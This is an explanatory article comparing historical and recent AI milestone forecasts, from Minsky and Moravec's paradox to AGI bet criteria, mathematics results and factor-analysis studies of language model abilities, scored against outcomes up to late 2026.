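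In 1967 Minsky wrote that within a generation the problem of creating artificial intelligence would be "substantially solved". He later said that his view in 1970 had been closer to John McCarthy's joke that an intelligent system would take between four and four hundred years. The earliest record Muehlhauser could find of Minsky saying so is from 1981.

The second quotation is Simon's 1960 forecast that machines would be able to do "any work that a man can do" within twenty years. The date was badly wrong, but his forecast of the order in which machines would take over tasks has held up much better. In the same passage, he expected people to keep the work where machines would have the smallest advantage. His examples were some manual work, operating earth-moving equipment, some kinds of problem-solving, and services that depend on meeting people face to face.

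The mathematician I. J. Good expected nearly the opposite order. In 1962 he suggested that the main difficulty was to give a machine the potential of a small lizard. He thought engineers could then build one with the intelligence of a baby for many times the cost, and a baby Newton for a little more. He guessed that this would happen by 1978. Programmers got machines to play draughts and prove theorems without first building one with a lizard's potential.

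### Moravec's paradox and his landscape

In 1988 the roboticist Hans Moravec wrote that it was comparatively easy to make computers perform like adults on intelligence tests or at draughts, but "difficult or impossible to give them the skills of a one-year-old" in perception and movement. This became known as Moravec's paradox, although Minsky and the roboticist Rodney Brooks made the same observation in the 1980s. Claude Shannon made a similar point in 1961. Muehlhauser quotes him as saying that long calculations were easy for computers, but pattern recognition, judgement and insight were unusually difficult.

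Moravec explained the pattern by evolution:

1. Natural selection keeps improving a useful skill, so the oldest skills are the most refined.
2. Perception and movement are extremely old, whereas abstract thought is perhaps less than 100,000 years old.
3. The old skills work without conscious effort, so people don't notice how complicated they are.
4. An engineer should therefore expect the skills that feel effortless to be the hardest to reproduce.

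In 1998 Moravec pictured human abilities as a landscape and the growing power of computers as a flood. Arithmetic and rote memorisation were in the lowlands, already under water. Chess and theorem proving were in the foothills, which the water had just reached. Locomotion, hand–eye coordination and social interaction were the peaks, and he expected the flood to cover them within another half-century.

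| Ability | Place | Did it happen? | Kind of system | Did unlike abilities follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Lowland | Yes, long before 1998 | Special-purpose | No |
| Rote memorisation | Lowland | Yes, long before 1998 | Special-purpose | No |
| Chess | Foothill | Yes, in 1997 | Special-purpose | No |
| Theorem proving | Foothill | One hard problem in 1996, many kinds in the 2020s | Special-purpose, then general-purpose | The general-purpose systems already had them |
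| Social interaction | Peak | In short typed conversations, by 2025 | General-purpose | The system already had them |
| Locomotion | Peak | Partly, in robots that walk over rough ground | Special-purpose | No |
| Hand–eye coordination | Peak | Not at a human level | – | – |

Moravec's 1998 ordering of seven abilities looks very good, but most of it was no longer a forecast by then. It contains 16 pairs in which machines were expected to master one ability before the other. In 13 of them, the earlier ability was arithmetic, memorisation or chess, which machines had already mastered. The other three pairs put theorem proving before locomotion, hand–eye coordination and social interaction. Moravec seems to have been right about locomotion and hand–eye coordination. Social interaction is doubtful, because language models became convincing in typed conversation at about the time they became good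 at proofs.

### Testing the paradox

The best evidence against the paradox comes from perception, one of the oldest animal skills. In 2015 researchers reported programs that named the objects in a standard set of photographs with fewer errors than the roughly 5% estimated for a careful person. In 2016 Microsoft reported a system that transcribed telephone conversations about as accurately as professional transcribers. No machine could then write a sound essay or solve most olympiad mathematics problems, although these skills are much more recent and, on the evolutionary account, should have come before perception.

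A defender of Moravec can reply that these tests were narrow. A one-year-old names objects, but also follows them as they move, reaches for them and expects them to fall. The defender can add that Moravec expected machines to acquire perception as computers became more powerful.

The first reply is fair, but it makes the paradox harder to test, since one can always say that a successful program has only part of the skill. The second doesn't explain why computing power helped with photographs so much sooner than with housework. One explanation concerns how programs acquire a skill and has little to do with the skill's age. People can't describe how they recognise a face, which is a serious obstacle for a programmer who has to write down the rules but matters much less when a neural network learns from labelled photographs. The network needs examples, and the web supplied huge numbers of pictures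 and sentences but no comparable record of how hands fold a shirt. Shannon had come close to part of this explanation in 1961, when he suggested that pattern recognition and translation might need a new type of computer in which each function was spread over many components.

Moravec's evolutionary argument gives no clear prediction for language. He reasoned that effortless skills are hard to reproduce because they are old, and that newer skills should be easier. Language is effortless for nearly everyone but very young compared with sight or movement. Programmers struggled with it for decades, and then machines learned a great deal of it from text within a few years.

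The computer scientist Arvind Narayanan makes a more basic criticism. He regards the paradox as a statement about "what the AI community finds it worthwhile to work on", with no power to predict which problems will be hard for AI. To see why this matters, sort tasks by whether they are easy or hard for people and for machines:

| | Easy for machines | Hard for machines |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy for people** | Noticing that a room is dark | Tidying a strange kitchen |
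| **Hard for people** | Multiplying ten-digit numbers | Forecasting the weather two months ahead |

Moravec's paradox is about tasks that are easy for people but hard for machines, and tasks that are hard for people but easy for machines. Tasks that are easy for both or hard for both seldom surprise anyone, so people rarely mention them, but they count against any general rule that what is easy for people is hard for machines and vice versa. Testing such a rule would require a random sample from a list of all tasks, and no such list exists. Most of the examples people give were chosen because they fit the rule.

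Brooks traces the choice of examples to early AI research, which he says treated intelligence as "the things that highly educated male scientists found challenging", such as chess and proving theorems. Not all researchers can have assumed, as the usual account has it, that seeing and walking would soon follow once machines could do these things. The 1974 IEEE Spectrum article listed the perception of real-world scenes and speech among the field's fundamental unsolved problems, and said that researchers were still far from a satisfactory solution. Even so, it reported that experts expected an accurate dictation machine by the mid-1980s, which proved far too early.

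A weaker version of the paradox survives all these objections. How hard a task feels to a person is a poor guide to how hard it will be for a machine. This undermines the old inference from chess, but it doesn't predict which task machines will master next.

### Driverless taxis and household robots

Driving and housework both combine perception with movement in surroundings that nobody has fully specified. By 2025 they had reached very different stages.

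Waymo, a sister company of Google, opened a driverless taxi service to the public in Phoenix in 2020. By the end of 2025 it was also carrying paying passengers in San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. Machines had by then met the milestone of driving ordinary passengers through city traffic with nobody at the wheel, but not the stricter version of driving anywhere a competent person can, because the cars worked only within areas the company had chosen and mapped.

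Waymo's software interprets data from cameras, radar and laser sensors to drive a car, and it can't do anything else. Building it didn't lead to unrelated abilities. As a milestone, driving therefore resembles chess more than language, and it was a poor warning sign of AGI.

However, Waymo employs people who can advise a car remotely when its software can't determine with confidence what to do. In December 2025 a power cut in San Francisco knocked out traffic lights, and many of the company's cars stopped in the road. Waymo explained that the software treats a dark traffic light as a four-way stop but sometimes sends staff a request to confirm, and that these requests had piled up. The service therefore still relied on some general intelligence from human staff. A version that never needed such help would be a harder milestone, and perhaps a better sign of broad ability.

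Household robots were much further behind. In April 2025 the company Physical Intelligence described π0.5, a model that controls a wheeled robot with two arms. It was trained on data from robots in about a hundred homes, from other robots and from the web. In homes outside its training data, it put dishes in the sink and clothes in a laundry basket, but sometimes failed. In October 2025 another company, 1X, began taking orders for Neo, a $20,000 humanoid robot for the home. For chores Neo had not learned, 1X planned to have an employee control it remotely. Both accounts come from the companies selling or developing the robots, and neither describes a robot that could take over the chores in an unfamiliar house.

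Housework may also differ from driving in the kind of system that masters it. Physical Intelligence built π0.5 by taking a model already trained on pictures and text and training it to control robots. If robots of this type succeed, a fairly general system will have reached one of Moravec's peaks using knowledge acquired elsewhere. Engineers might still find a special-purpose shortcut, but they have less to rely on in a stranger's kitchen than on a road, which has lanes, signs and rules that everyone is supposed to follow.

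## Lists published since 2009, compared with what happened

The more recent lists were written after Deep Blue had won at chess without having general intelligence, and several include rules to prevent similarly specialized programs from meeting their milestones. Five of these lists are specific enough to score item by item. A sixth, the 32 tasks that Katja Grace and colleagues asked AI researchers about in 2016, has an expected date for every task, so it is better for testing whether milestones were met in the expected order.

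### What the lists asked for

*How Long Till Human-Level AI?* (Goertzel, Baum and Goertzel, 2010) reports a survey of 21 people at AGI-09, a conference on artificial general intelligence held in Washington in March 2009. All but four were actively doing AI research. They estimated when a machine would pass the Turing test, solve problems as well as a third-grade pupil (a child of eight or nine), do Nobel-quality science, and go beyond human intelligence. The academic version, *How long until human-level AI?* (Baum, Goertzel and Goertzel, 2011), reports that the participants disagreed strongly about both the dates and the order. They agreed only that superhuman intelligence would not come before the other three milestones.

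One participant expected Nobel-quality science to be easier than the Turing test, because a machine that clever would have to "skillfully hide such mental superiorities" to seem human. This was much less of an obstacle than the participant thought. In 2025, written instructions were enough to make GPT-4.5 hide them behind a teenage persona. Computers had already mastered chess without general intelligence, and another participant pointed out that better language processing might similarly get a machine through a third-grade exam without making it as intelligent as the child.

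The participants were less successful in predicting how machines would reach the milestones. According to AI Impacts' *AGI-09 Survey*, a strong majority favoured designs that integrate many approaches over any single technique, and assuming $100 billion in funding changed their predicted dates by only a few years. The systems that later met two of their milestones came mainly from one technique, training large networks to predict text, and were very expensive to develop.

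Etzioni's 2020 list has four warning signs, which he called canaries. *The State of AI Ethics Report* left out one of them, the AI doctor, when it summarised his article. The doctor would have to read scans and also interview patients, consider complications and consult colleagues. He would count driving only once machines did it as well as people. He asked for limited versions of the Turing test, such as a substantive conversation on a rich topic, because he thought a full pass would show that human-level AI had already arrived.

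The remaining canary is a program that formulates its own learning problems. In Stanford HAI's *Is GPT-3 Intelligent?* (2020), Etzioni said this was probably the most interesting of the four. To build a spam filter, people decide that spam is worth catching, collect and label messages, and choose a loss function, the formula that scores the program's errors. The machine only finds the regularities in the data, the "last mile" of the work. Etzioni said in October 2020 that none of the four milestones had been met yet.

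The forecasting site Metaculus wanted a definition of AGI that a judge could apply. Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested, and publicly known of?* asked for one system that can do four things:

- pass a Turing test of the kind that would win the silver award in the Loebner competition;
- score at least 90% on a robust set of Winograd-type pronoun puzzles;
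- match the 75th percentile of students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American college entrance exam, from images of the pages and with fewer than ten SAT papers in its training data;
- learn the Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* well enough to explore all 24 rooms in under 100 hours of play.

The system also had to be "unified", so that it could, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam question. The site later changed "Artificial General Intelligence" in the title to "weakly general AI".

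Marcus, a cognitive scientist and critic of current AI, wrote his list after Elon Musk predicted AGI by 2029. In *Dear Elon Musk, here are five things you might want to consider about AGI* (2022), he offered to bet $100,000 that machines would not manage three of five tasks in 2029. Others who agreed with him raised the stake to $500,000, but a week later Musk had not replied. Fortune (2022) described the tasks as things an AGI would need to be able to do "some" of, so no single task is a precondition. Marcus would concede the argument to Musk if machines managed three, so the set as a whole is close to a proof of AGI.

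Marcus and Brundage kept four of those tasks and added six for the bet in *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* (2024). They dropped the cooking task, partly so that the outcome would not depend on progress in hardware. Brundage, an AI policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, wins if AI can do eight of the ten tasks by the end of 2027. Both regard eight successes as strong evidence that AI has achieved the "general" in AGI.

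### The score in October 2026

The table merges the four tasks that appear in both Marcus's list and the bet, which leaves 23 items. "Unsettled" means that machines may well be able to do the task, but nobody has published a test that matches the task's wording.

| List | Item | Did it happen? | Kind of system | Did unlike abilities follow? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AGI-09 | Pass the Turing test | Yes, in five-minute chats (2025) | General-purpose | The system already had them |
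| AGI-09 | Solve problems like a third-grade pupil | Yes, in written work, by about 2023 | General-purpose | Yes, in later language models |
| AGI-09 | Nobel-quality science | Partly, as a tool | Special-purpose (AlphaFold) | No |
| AGI-09 | Superhuman intelligence | No | – | – |
| Etzioni | Formulate learning problems | Partly, on request | General-purpose | The system already had them |
| Etzioni | Drive as well as a person | Partly, in mapped areas | Special-purpose | No |
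| Etzioni | Do a doctor's whole job | Partly, in typed consultations | Language model tuned for medicine | The underlying model already had them |
| Etzioni | Converse on a rich topic | Yes, by about 2023 | General-purpose | The system already had them |
| Metaculus | Loebner-type Turing test | Unsettled | – | – |
| Metaculus | 90% on pronoun puzzles | Yes, on the original set (2019) | Language model trained for the puzzles | Yes, in later language models |
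| Metaculus | SAT mathematics | Yes, by score (2023) | General-purpose | The system already had them |
| Metaculus | *Montezuma's Revenge* | Not shown within 100 hours | – | – |
| Marcus, bet | Follow a new film | Unsettled | – | – |
| Marcus, bet | Understand a new novel | Unsettled, probably yes | – | – |
| Marcus | Cook in any kitchen | No | – | – |
| Marcus, bet | Write 10,000 lines of bug-free code | Partly, but not reliably | General-purpose | The system already had them |
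| Marcus, bet | Formalise arbitrary proofs | Partly | Language models, some tuned for mathematics | The underlying models already had them |
| Bet | Write obituaries without inventions | Unsettled | – | – |
| Bet | Learn almost any new video game | Partly | General-purpose | The system already had them |
| Bet | Write legal briefs without invented cases | Unsettled | – | – |
| Bet | Write Pulitzer-calibre books | No | – | – |
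| Bet | Write Oscar-calibre screenplays | No | – | – |
| Bet | Make Nobel-calibre discoveries almost unaided | No | – | – |

Five of the milestones have happened, seven have partly happened, five are unsettled and six have not happened. Few had dates. The median participant at AGI-09 gave a 50% chance of a Turing-test pass by 2040, and GPT-4.5 passed about fifteen years before that. Marcus and Brundage's deadline is more than a year away, and Marcus's own is three years away.

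The doctor milestone counts as partly met. The best evidence is a trial that Google researchers published in Nature in 2025. AMIE, a language model tuned for medical consultations, diagnosed actors playing patients more accurately over text chat than 20 primary-care doctors did. Doctors do not usually work by text chat, and the trial did not cover physical examination or a real patient's later care.

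When asked for a spam filter, a coding agent (a language model that writes and runs programs) can set up the learning problem by collecting and labelling data and choosing a loss function. Etzioni also had in mind starting from a motive, which is much harder than carrying out these steps on request. In his example of human learning, a teenager wants to be independent of their parents, decides to learn to drive, and notices while practising that parallel parking needs work.

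### How the wording changes the count

A strict judge might remove the third-grade pupil, because a real pupil also solves problems away from paper, and the SAT score, because outsiders can't check how many exams were in the training data. That would leave three successes out of 23. A generous judge who accepted every partial and unsettled item would count 17. Most of the gap comes from how they interpret a few words such as "reliably", "arbitrary" and "almost any".

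The bug-free code milestone requires an AI system to write 10,000 lines reliably. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (SWE is software engineering) predicts that by the end of 2026 AI systems will complete half of the programming jobs that would take people years, provided the results are easy to check and the work needs few new ideas. At a 90% success rate, it predicts they will manage only jobs that would take people hours or days. Such a system could pass only if the judge ignored the word "reliably".

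Marcus and Brundage made the proof task more precise after the mathematician Daniel Litt raised concerns. The task is to translate published proofs into a formal language that a computer can check. The test now uses 20 papers that rely only on results already in the libraries of formal mathematics, or within a few pages of them, and the machine must translate all 20 correctly. Limiting the choice of papers makes the test easier, but requiring a perfect score makes it much harder. A system with an independent 95% chance of success on each paper would pass only about 36% of the time (0.95²⁰).

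The same evidence can also satisfy one list and not another. The 2025 Turing-test result is enough for AGI-09, which asked for a conversation good enough to pass as human. The Metaculus version, based on the Loebner Silver Prize, requires more. Judges in past Loebner contests deliberately asked chatbots trick questions, whereas most interrogators in the 2025 test made small talk. *On the Loebner Silver Prize (a Turing test)* (2023) argues that such questioning makes this the hardest of the four Metaculus criteria, because it is the only one with an opponent. Etzioni would have begun by giving the machine a full SAT, including the essays.

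AGI-09 participants gave dates for AI "performing Nobel-quality scientific work". In 2024 Demis Hassabis and John Jumper of DeepMind shared the Nobel Prize in Chemistry for the protein program AlphaFold, and one could say that AlphaFold did some of that work. Marcus and Brundage ruled out that reading by adding "with little or no human involvement".

Ethan Mollick, a professor of management, counted three of the four Metaculus criteria as met, according to Blockchain.News' *Metacalculus Bet Update* (2026). He credited GPT-4.5 with passing the Turing test, GPT-3 with the pronoun puzzles and GPT-4 with the SAT, but the rules require one system to meet all four criteria. GPT-3 is also a doubtful choice for the puzzles, because OpenAI's 2020 paper on the model reports a score of about 78% on Winogrande, the puzzle set that Metaculus names as an example. Newer models would do better on all three,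 but one of them would still have to be tested on them and on playing *Montezuma's Revenge*.

When the question was new, Metaculus users expected success in about 2055. A copy of Anthony (2020), *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised, tested, and publicly announced?*, from October 2025 gives October 2027. By July 2026 the site's list of questions gave August 2028, ten months later, although language models had improved a good deal in between. The date may have moved back because the question requires a demonstration, and forecasters may be estimating when someone will take the trouble to complete the test.

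The number of tasks required can matter as much as their wording. Brundage needs eight successes out of ten, and three of the ten tasks are the Pulitzer-calibre books, the Oscar-calibre screenplays and the Nobel-calibre discoveries. Even if AI does the other seven, he needs one of these. One reader of the bet objected that few people could do any of the three, so they require more than AGI on most definitions. Brundage still accepted 10 to 1 odds against himself, risking $20,000 to win $2,000, odds that are fair only to someone at least 91% sure of winning. In January 2025, forecasters on Metaculus' question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave him a 17% chance. They also gave a 96% chance that AI would complete more than two of Marcus's original five tasks before 2030.

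Marcus, who is a party to the bet, judged at the end of 2025 that no system had solved more than four of the ten, "or maybe any". That range, from none to four, leaves much for the judges to decide.

### The AI Impacts tasks and the order of success

In the 2016 survey, Grace, who founded the research group AI Impacts, asked respondents for the year by which AI would be as likely as not to be able to do each task. She repeated the survey in 2022. Scott Alexander scored the answers in Asterisk in mid-2023 and counted eleven tasks as done. Six were done earlier than the median prediction from 2016, two in the predicted year, and three up to a year late. Five others were overdue, including folding laundry and beating the best human players of the video game Angry Birds.

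The researchers surveyed in 2016 predicted the order in which tasks would be finished better than chance. When each finished task is paired with each unfinished one, their median forecasts differ in 174 pairs. In 115 of these, about two-thirds, they had expected the finished task first, compared with the half that guessing would give. The order predicted in the 2022 survey was less accurate, with a correlation of only 0.1 to 0.2 with the actual order.

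Nine tasks that Alexander counts as done came earlier than the 2022 respondents predicted. Some had already happened when the respondents answered, including a win at poker in 2019 that they expected in 2027. Alexander also marks two tasks, transcribing speech and building a 3D model from a video, as done in one of his tables and not done in the other, so the total can differ depending on which table is used.

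Mathematics has upset the 2016 order since then. The table gives a selection of the tasks, with more recent results for the last two.

| Task | 2016 median | 2022 median | When it happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beat the best Angry Birds players | 2020 | 2024 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Fold laundry as well as the best people | 2021–22 | 2027 | Not by mid-2023 |
| Write a high-school history essay | 2023 | 2025 | 2023 |
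| Answer questions that have no definite answer | 2026 | 2032 | 2022 |
| Explain its moves in a computer game | 2026 | 2031 | 2022 |
| Match the top students in the Putnam competition | 2051 | 2027 | 2025, by DeepSeek's account |
| Prove theorems worthy of a top mathematics journal | 2066 | 2037 | Arguably 2026 |

The Putnam is a very hard annual mathematics exam for North American undergraduates. In November 2025 DeepSeek reported that DeepSeekMath-V2, a language model trained specially to write and check proofs, scored 118 out of 120 on the previous year's paper, on which the best student had scored 90. The paper had been public for a year by then, so the score was weaker evidence than one from the day of the exam. In 2016 the researchers expected machines to fold laundry about thirty years before they could do this well on the Putnam, but household robots in 2025 still sometimes failed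 to get clothes into a basket.

Marcus's order has held up no better. He arranged his five tasks from the easiest for most people to those that need the most expertise. Machines have made far more progress on formalising proofs, which he put last, than on cooking in a stranger's kitchen, which he put third.

### Mathematics from the olympiad to open problems

Mathematical proof is a good test of the newer lists because it has appeared on lists of milestones since Simon's 1957 predictions, and machines have recently improved at it in clearly measured steps.

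The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets the world's best school pupils six problems, each worth seven points. In 2024 two special-purpose DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2, together scored 28 points out of 42, which is silver-medal standard. People first translated the problems into formal languages. AlphaProof then used AlphaZero's method to search for proofs in one of these languages, Lean, which lets a computer check every step. AlphaProof took up to three days on some problems, while pupils have nine hours for all six.

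A year later, DeepMind entered a version of Gemini, its general-purpose language model, with a reasoning mode called Deep Think. It read the problems and wrote its proofs in English, within the time limit. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) records its score as 35 out of 42, enough for gold. OpenAI reported the same score for an experimental model. Both models failed the sixth problem, usually the hardest. At the 2026 olympiad in Shanghai, several AI systems scored a perfect 42, according to Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who forecasts AI progress, in Planned Obsolescence (2026).

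Olympiad problems may require ingenuity, but they need only school mathematics. Tier 4 of FrontierMath, a benchmark from the research group Epoch AI, consists of research-level problems with answers that a computer can check. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best system solved about 5% of its 50 problems. In June 2026 Epoch issued a corrected version with 43 problems, after an update that dealt with errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems. *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI, reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on this version in September. Astra later solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the tier saturated.

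The two percentages come from different sets, but the corrections can't account for the rise. Even if 42% of the original Tier 4 answers had been wrong, a perfect solver would still have scored about 58%. Results went from a few problems solved to almost all of them in fourteen months.

A model can sometimes find the right answer to a FrontierMath problem without a valid proof, and the problems already have known answers. Open problems avoid both weaknesses when a computer checks the proof. Cotra counts more than a dozen open questions that AI agents settled in the summer of 2026, with proofs or counterexamples verified by proof checkers. In January she had given AI about a 20% chance of writing a paper fit for a top mathematics or computer science journal by the end of the year. Several people objected that the agents still couldn't explain their results well enough to write the paper, so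 she calls the outcome ambiguous, though "beaten in spirit". The AI Impacts milestone requires only theorems of publishable difficulty, so the same work comes closer to meeting it than to meeting hers.

On 6 October 2026 OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released*, an article by The Next Web, says they include a result on the zeros of the Riemann zeta function and a proof of the Hodge conjecture, one of the most famous open problems, for a special class of objects called CM abelian varieties. If these results are correct, they go far beyond what any exam tests. But OpenAI warns that manuscripts without a formal proof could contain errors, and mathematicians have not had time to check them.

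Many of the manuscripts include proofs in Lean. A successful check shows that the proof establishes the formal statement, but not that the statement means what the accompanying paper claims, or that the result is new or interesting. Until someone reads the definitions, the 722 manuscripts are good evidence that the model can produce a lot of mathematics, but only provisional evidence of how good that mathematics is.

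It is harder to say which of these systems were general-purpose. AlphaProof was not, but Astra is, since OpenAI sells it for programming, writing and much else. Gemini Deep Think was built on a general-purpose model, but DeepMind said it had given the olympiad version extra training in proof, a collection of good solutions to mathematics problems and some hints about how to approach IMO questions. DeepSeekMath-V2 was even more specialised. Nobody outside OpenAI can test what else the system that produced the 722 manuscripts can do.

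AI has also succeeded in mathematics without gaining every other ability. When Cotra reviewed her ten forecasts in August 2026, with help from two AI models, she found mathematics well ahead of her expectations, video roughly on track, and games a bit ahead. The model Claude Fable had finished a Pokémon game in about 50 hours of play. In the card game Slay the Spire, AI agents with software built for the game won six of ten runs at the lowest difficulty, but none of 21 runs two levels higher. She found no documented case of an AI organising a children's birthday party from start to finish, and thought organising a wedding was clearly out of reach.

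### Which kind of system came first

If newer milestones are better signs of general ability than chess was, the systems that met them should mostly have been general-purpose. In the first table, general-purpose systems met all four milestones that were clearly reached after 2020: the short Turing test, the third-grade work, the conversation and the SAT score. A language model with special training met the pronoun puzzle milestone in 2019.

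The AI Impacts list gives a larger sample, and Alexander counts ten of its tasks as done between 2021 and 2023. ChatGPT was the first to do five of them, including explaining its moves in a game and answering questions that have no definite answer. A language model also wrote the history essay, and a language model with further training on code was writing simple Python programs by 2021. In those years, only special-purpose vision and speech programs could do the other three tasks: grouping unfamiliar objects, building a 3D model from a video and transcribing speech.

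The hypothesis therefore holds for most of the items, with clear exceptions. Special-purpose systems came first in driving, protein structure, olympiad mathematics at silver level, and several tasks of seeing and hearing. They may also have come first at *Montezuma's Revenge*. In 2018 OpenAI reported an Atari-playing program that sometimes found all 24 rooms, though after far more than 100 hours of play. General-purpose systems have mostly been first at tasks where both the question and the answer can be written down. Such tasks make up a large part of intellectual work, but the pattern gives no reason to expect a language model to be first at physical tasks such as folding laundry.

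The lists also had fewer independent successes than it seems. Closely related language models met the milestones for conversation, the school essay, the factual questions and the third-grade work, all within about a year. This is better evidence that those models had broad abilities than that a list-maker had foreseen several separate developments.

Another possible explanation for the result is that the list-makers had learned from chess and wrote rules that special-purpose systems could not satisfy. Etzioni rejected games for this reason. Marcus contrasted AGI with "narrow AI like playing chess or folding proteins" and in 2024 clarified that one system would have to do his three tasks. The bet with Brundage lets developers adapt a system to a task, but only within modest limits, with suggested figures of $1 million of computing and ten person-weeks of work. Under such rules, only a general-purpose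 system can satisfy an item, whether or not a special-purpose system could do the same task.

That explanation works for Metaculus, Marcus and the bet, but Grace's survey had no such rule. Its tasks included poker, StarCraft and Angry Birds, and any program could count. Even so, language models were first at seven of the ten tasks done between 2021 and 2023. But companies have spent far more on language models since 2020 than on programs for single tasks, so being first doesn't show that a general-purpose system was necessary. A cheap special-purpose program might also have done some of these tasks.

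A more serious objection is that laboratories train their models towards published tests. Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus, in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* (2026), call high benchmark performance "often gameable" and argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence across many environments rather than success on a fixed set of tasks. A contributor to the Effective Altruism Forum shows how this could happen with the Metaculus criteria in *None of these indicators actually imply that the “AGI” meeting them would be dangerous or catastrophic to humanity*. A developer could train GPT-5 further on SAT questions, pronoun puzzles and *Montezuma's Revenge*. The result would count as unified because it would be one network that could also discuss its answers, but the extra training would probably make it worse at other things.

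In mathematics, the suspicion that models memorised the answers has some basis. OpenAI funded the development of FrontierMath, and Epoch disclosed in January 2025 that OpenAI had access to most of the problems and solutions Epoch had written by then, apart from a held-out set. OpenAI had agreed not to train on them. But memorisation can't explain the perfect olympiad scores of 2026, because the problems were new, or a verified solution to a question nobody had answered before.

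But a laboratory can train a model for a subject without having seen the test questions. Developers can use mathematics problems with checkable answers, as DeepSeek did with R1. They can't do the same for a task like arranging a wedding, because a computer can't grade the result. Cotra says she chose the tasks in her own forecasts partly because they were easy to specify, and that such tasks are "disproportionately easier for AI systems". The same is probably true of every list here, since a milestone has to be specific before anyone can score it. The milestones reached so far therefore probably overstate how well the same systems would do at work that nobody has turned into a test.

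## Whether abilities rise together

A machine's score on one task is evidence of how well it would do on untested tasks only if its abilities tend to rise together. Psychologists have studied whether people's abilities rise together for more than a century, and since 2023 several research groups have applied the same statistical methods to language models.

Performance on a task is correlated with general capability if, within some group, those who do better at it also tend to do better at many other kinds of tasks. The correlation can depend on the group. Among children of all ages, height is correlated with reading ability because older children are taller and read better, but among ten-year-olds the correlation almost disappears. Similarly, chess skill could be a sign of wider ability in one group of machines but not in another.

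### The common factor in people

In 1904 the psychologist Charles Spearman observed that people who did well on one mental test also tended to do well on others, even when the tests had little in common. Later researchers found the same pattern with many other sets of tests and in many other populations and cultures. Spearman attributed the pattern to a single underlying variable, general intelligence, which he called g.

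Factor analysis, the statistical method that grew out of his work, models the correlations between tests as the result of a few hidden variables, called factors. Each test has a loading on each factor. With only one factor, the loading is the correlation between the test and the factor, and its square is the share of the test's variance (the spread in people's scores) that the factor accounts for. That share is 81% for a loading of 0.9 and 25% for a loading of 0.5. Principal component analysis, a related method, finds the weighted sum of the scores, called a component, that captures the most variance. In people, a single component typically accounts for 40–60% of the variance in a set of mental tests.

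A common factor summarises the correlations between test scores but does not explain them. It could come from one mental power that people use in every test, or from many separate skills that all benefit from good health and schooling. Either way, psychologists can estimate a person's general ability from a fairly short test. Even a task of little use in daily life, such as finding the next number in a series, can help because people who are good at it tend to be good at other things too.

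### A small program with an average IQ

An examiner learns very little from putting the same question to a machine built to continue number series. *A computer program capable of passing I.Q. tests* (Sanghi and Dowe, 2003) described a program of about 960 lines that began as an undergraduate project. It recognised the type of question from keywords. If a question mentioned a number and a sequence, for example, the program checked whether the numbers rose by a constant amount, rose by a constant factor, or followed one of a few other common rules. Given 7, 10, 13, 16, it would find the constant difference of 3 and answer 19.

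For word puzzles, the program searched a list of about 25,000 words. In one puzzle, the goal was to find letters that complete a word beginning with "wi" and start a word ending in "nt". A possible answer is "de", which makes "wide" and "dent".

The program could not answer questions about pictures, directions, comparisons, codes or the odd one out. When it couldn't read a multiple-choice question, Sanghi and Dowe gave it the average score for guessing, a quarter of a mark if there were four options. They also retyped most of the questions in a format it could handle.

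With this help, the program averaged 96.27 on twelve IQ tests, close to the human average of about 100. Its scores ranged from 59 to 112.5. It averaged about 106 on the eight tests from the psychologist Hans Eysenck and about 78 on the other four. It did best on tests that emphasised mathematics and logic, and worst on those that required general knowledge and language.

The retyping makes the average less impressive but doesn't weaken the example. A person with an IQ of 96 can hold a conversation, follow a recipe and learn a new card game. The program could do none of these, because its rules for number series were useless for anything else. As with chess, the correlation found in people did not hold for the machine.

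Sanghi and Dowe thought IQ tests were easy to automate because giving one takes so little intelligence. The examiner only reads out a list of questions with known answers, whereas the interrogator in a Turing test can choose each question based on the last reply. In 2011 the psychologist Douglas Detterman offered to help develop a unique set of intelligence tests for a computer, but doubted that anyone would take up the challenge soon. Dowe and Hernandez-Orallo (2012), in *IQ tests are not for machines, yet*, replied that somebody already had, citing the 2003 program. They were only half right, because the program had passed tests in familiar formats, and Sanghi and Dowe had acknowledged that it would fail a test whose questions it couldn't recognise.

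### Factor studies of language models

Language models could each have had a collection of unrelated skills, like the IQ program. For a long time there were too few capable models to check. Burnell and colleagues (2023) were the first to try, in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*. They analysed the results of 29 models on HELM, a broad collection of language tests, much as a psychologist would analyse people's scores on several exams. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) reports that the average correlation between two tasks in these results was 0.56. Burnell and colleagues found three factors, which they named reasoning, comprehension and language modelling.

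Within months, Ilić and Gignac (2023) published a larger study, *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, which analysed the scores of 591 models on 12 tests. Scores on different tests had an average correlation of 0.73. Neither one factor nor two fit the scores well enough, although the two factors were strongly correlated (0.78). Ilić and Gignac chose a general factor shared by all 12 tests, plus a weaker one for reading, writing and specialised knowledge. Loadings on the general factor ranged from 0.64 to 0.96 and averaged 0.81.

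Ilić and Gignac called this factor "artificial general ability". They asked in their paper's title whether it indicates general intelligence or achievement, meaning knowledge and skills a model acquired in training. The correlations can't show which it is, because a model with either would do well on many tests.

Later studies used other tests and newer models. *Danoliteracy of Generative Large Language Models* (2024) tested models in Danish. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* analysed benchmarks created since 2023, and *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) analysed ten widely used benchmarks.

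| Study | Sample | Method | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 models, HELM tasks | Factor analysis | Three factors |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 models, 12 tests | Factor analysis | General factor with 65.6% of the variance, plus a weaker one |
| *Danoliteracy* | Eight Danish-language tests | Principal components | One component with 75% |
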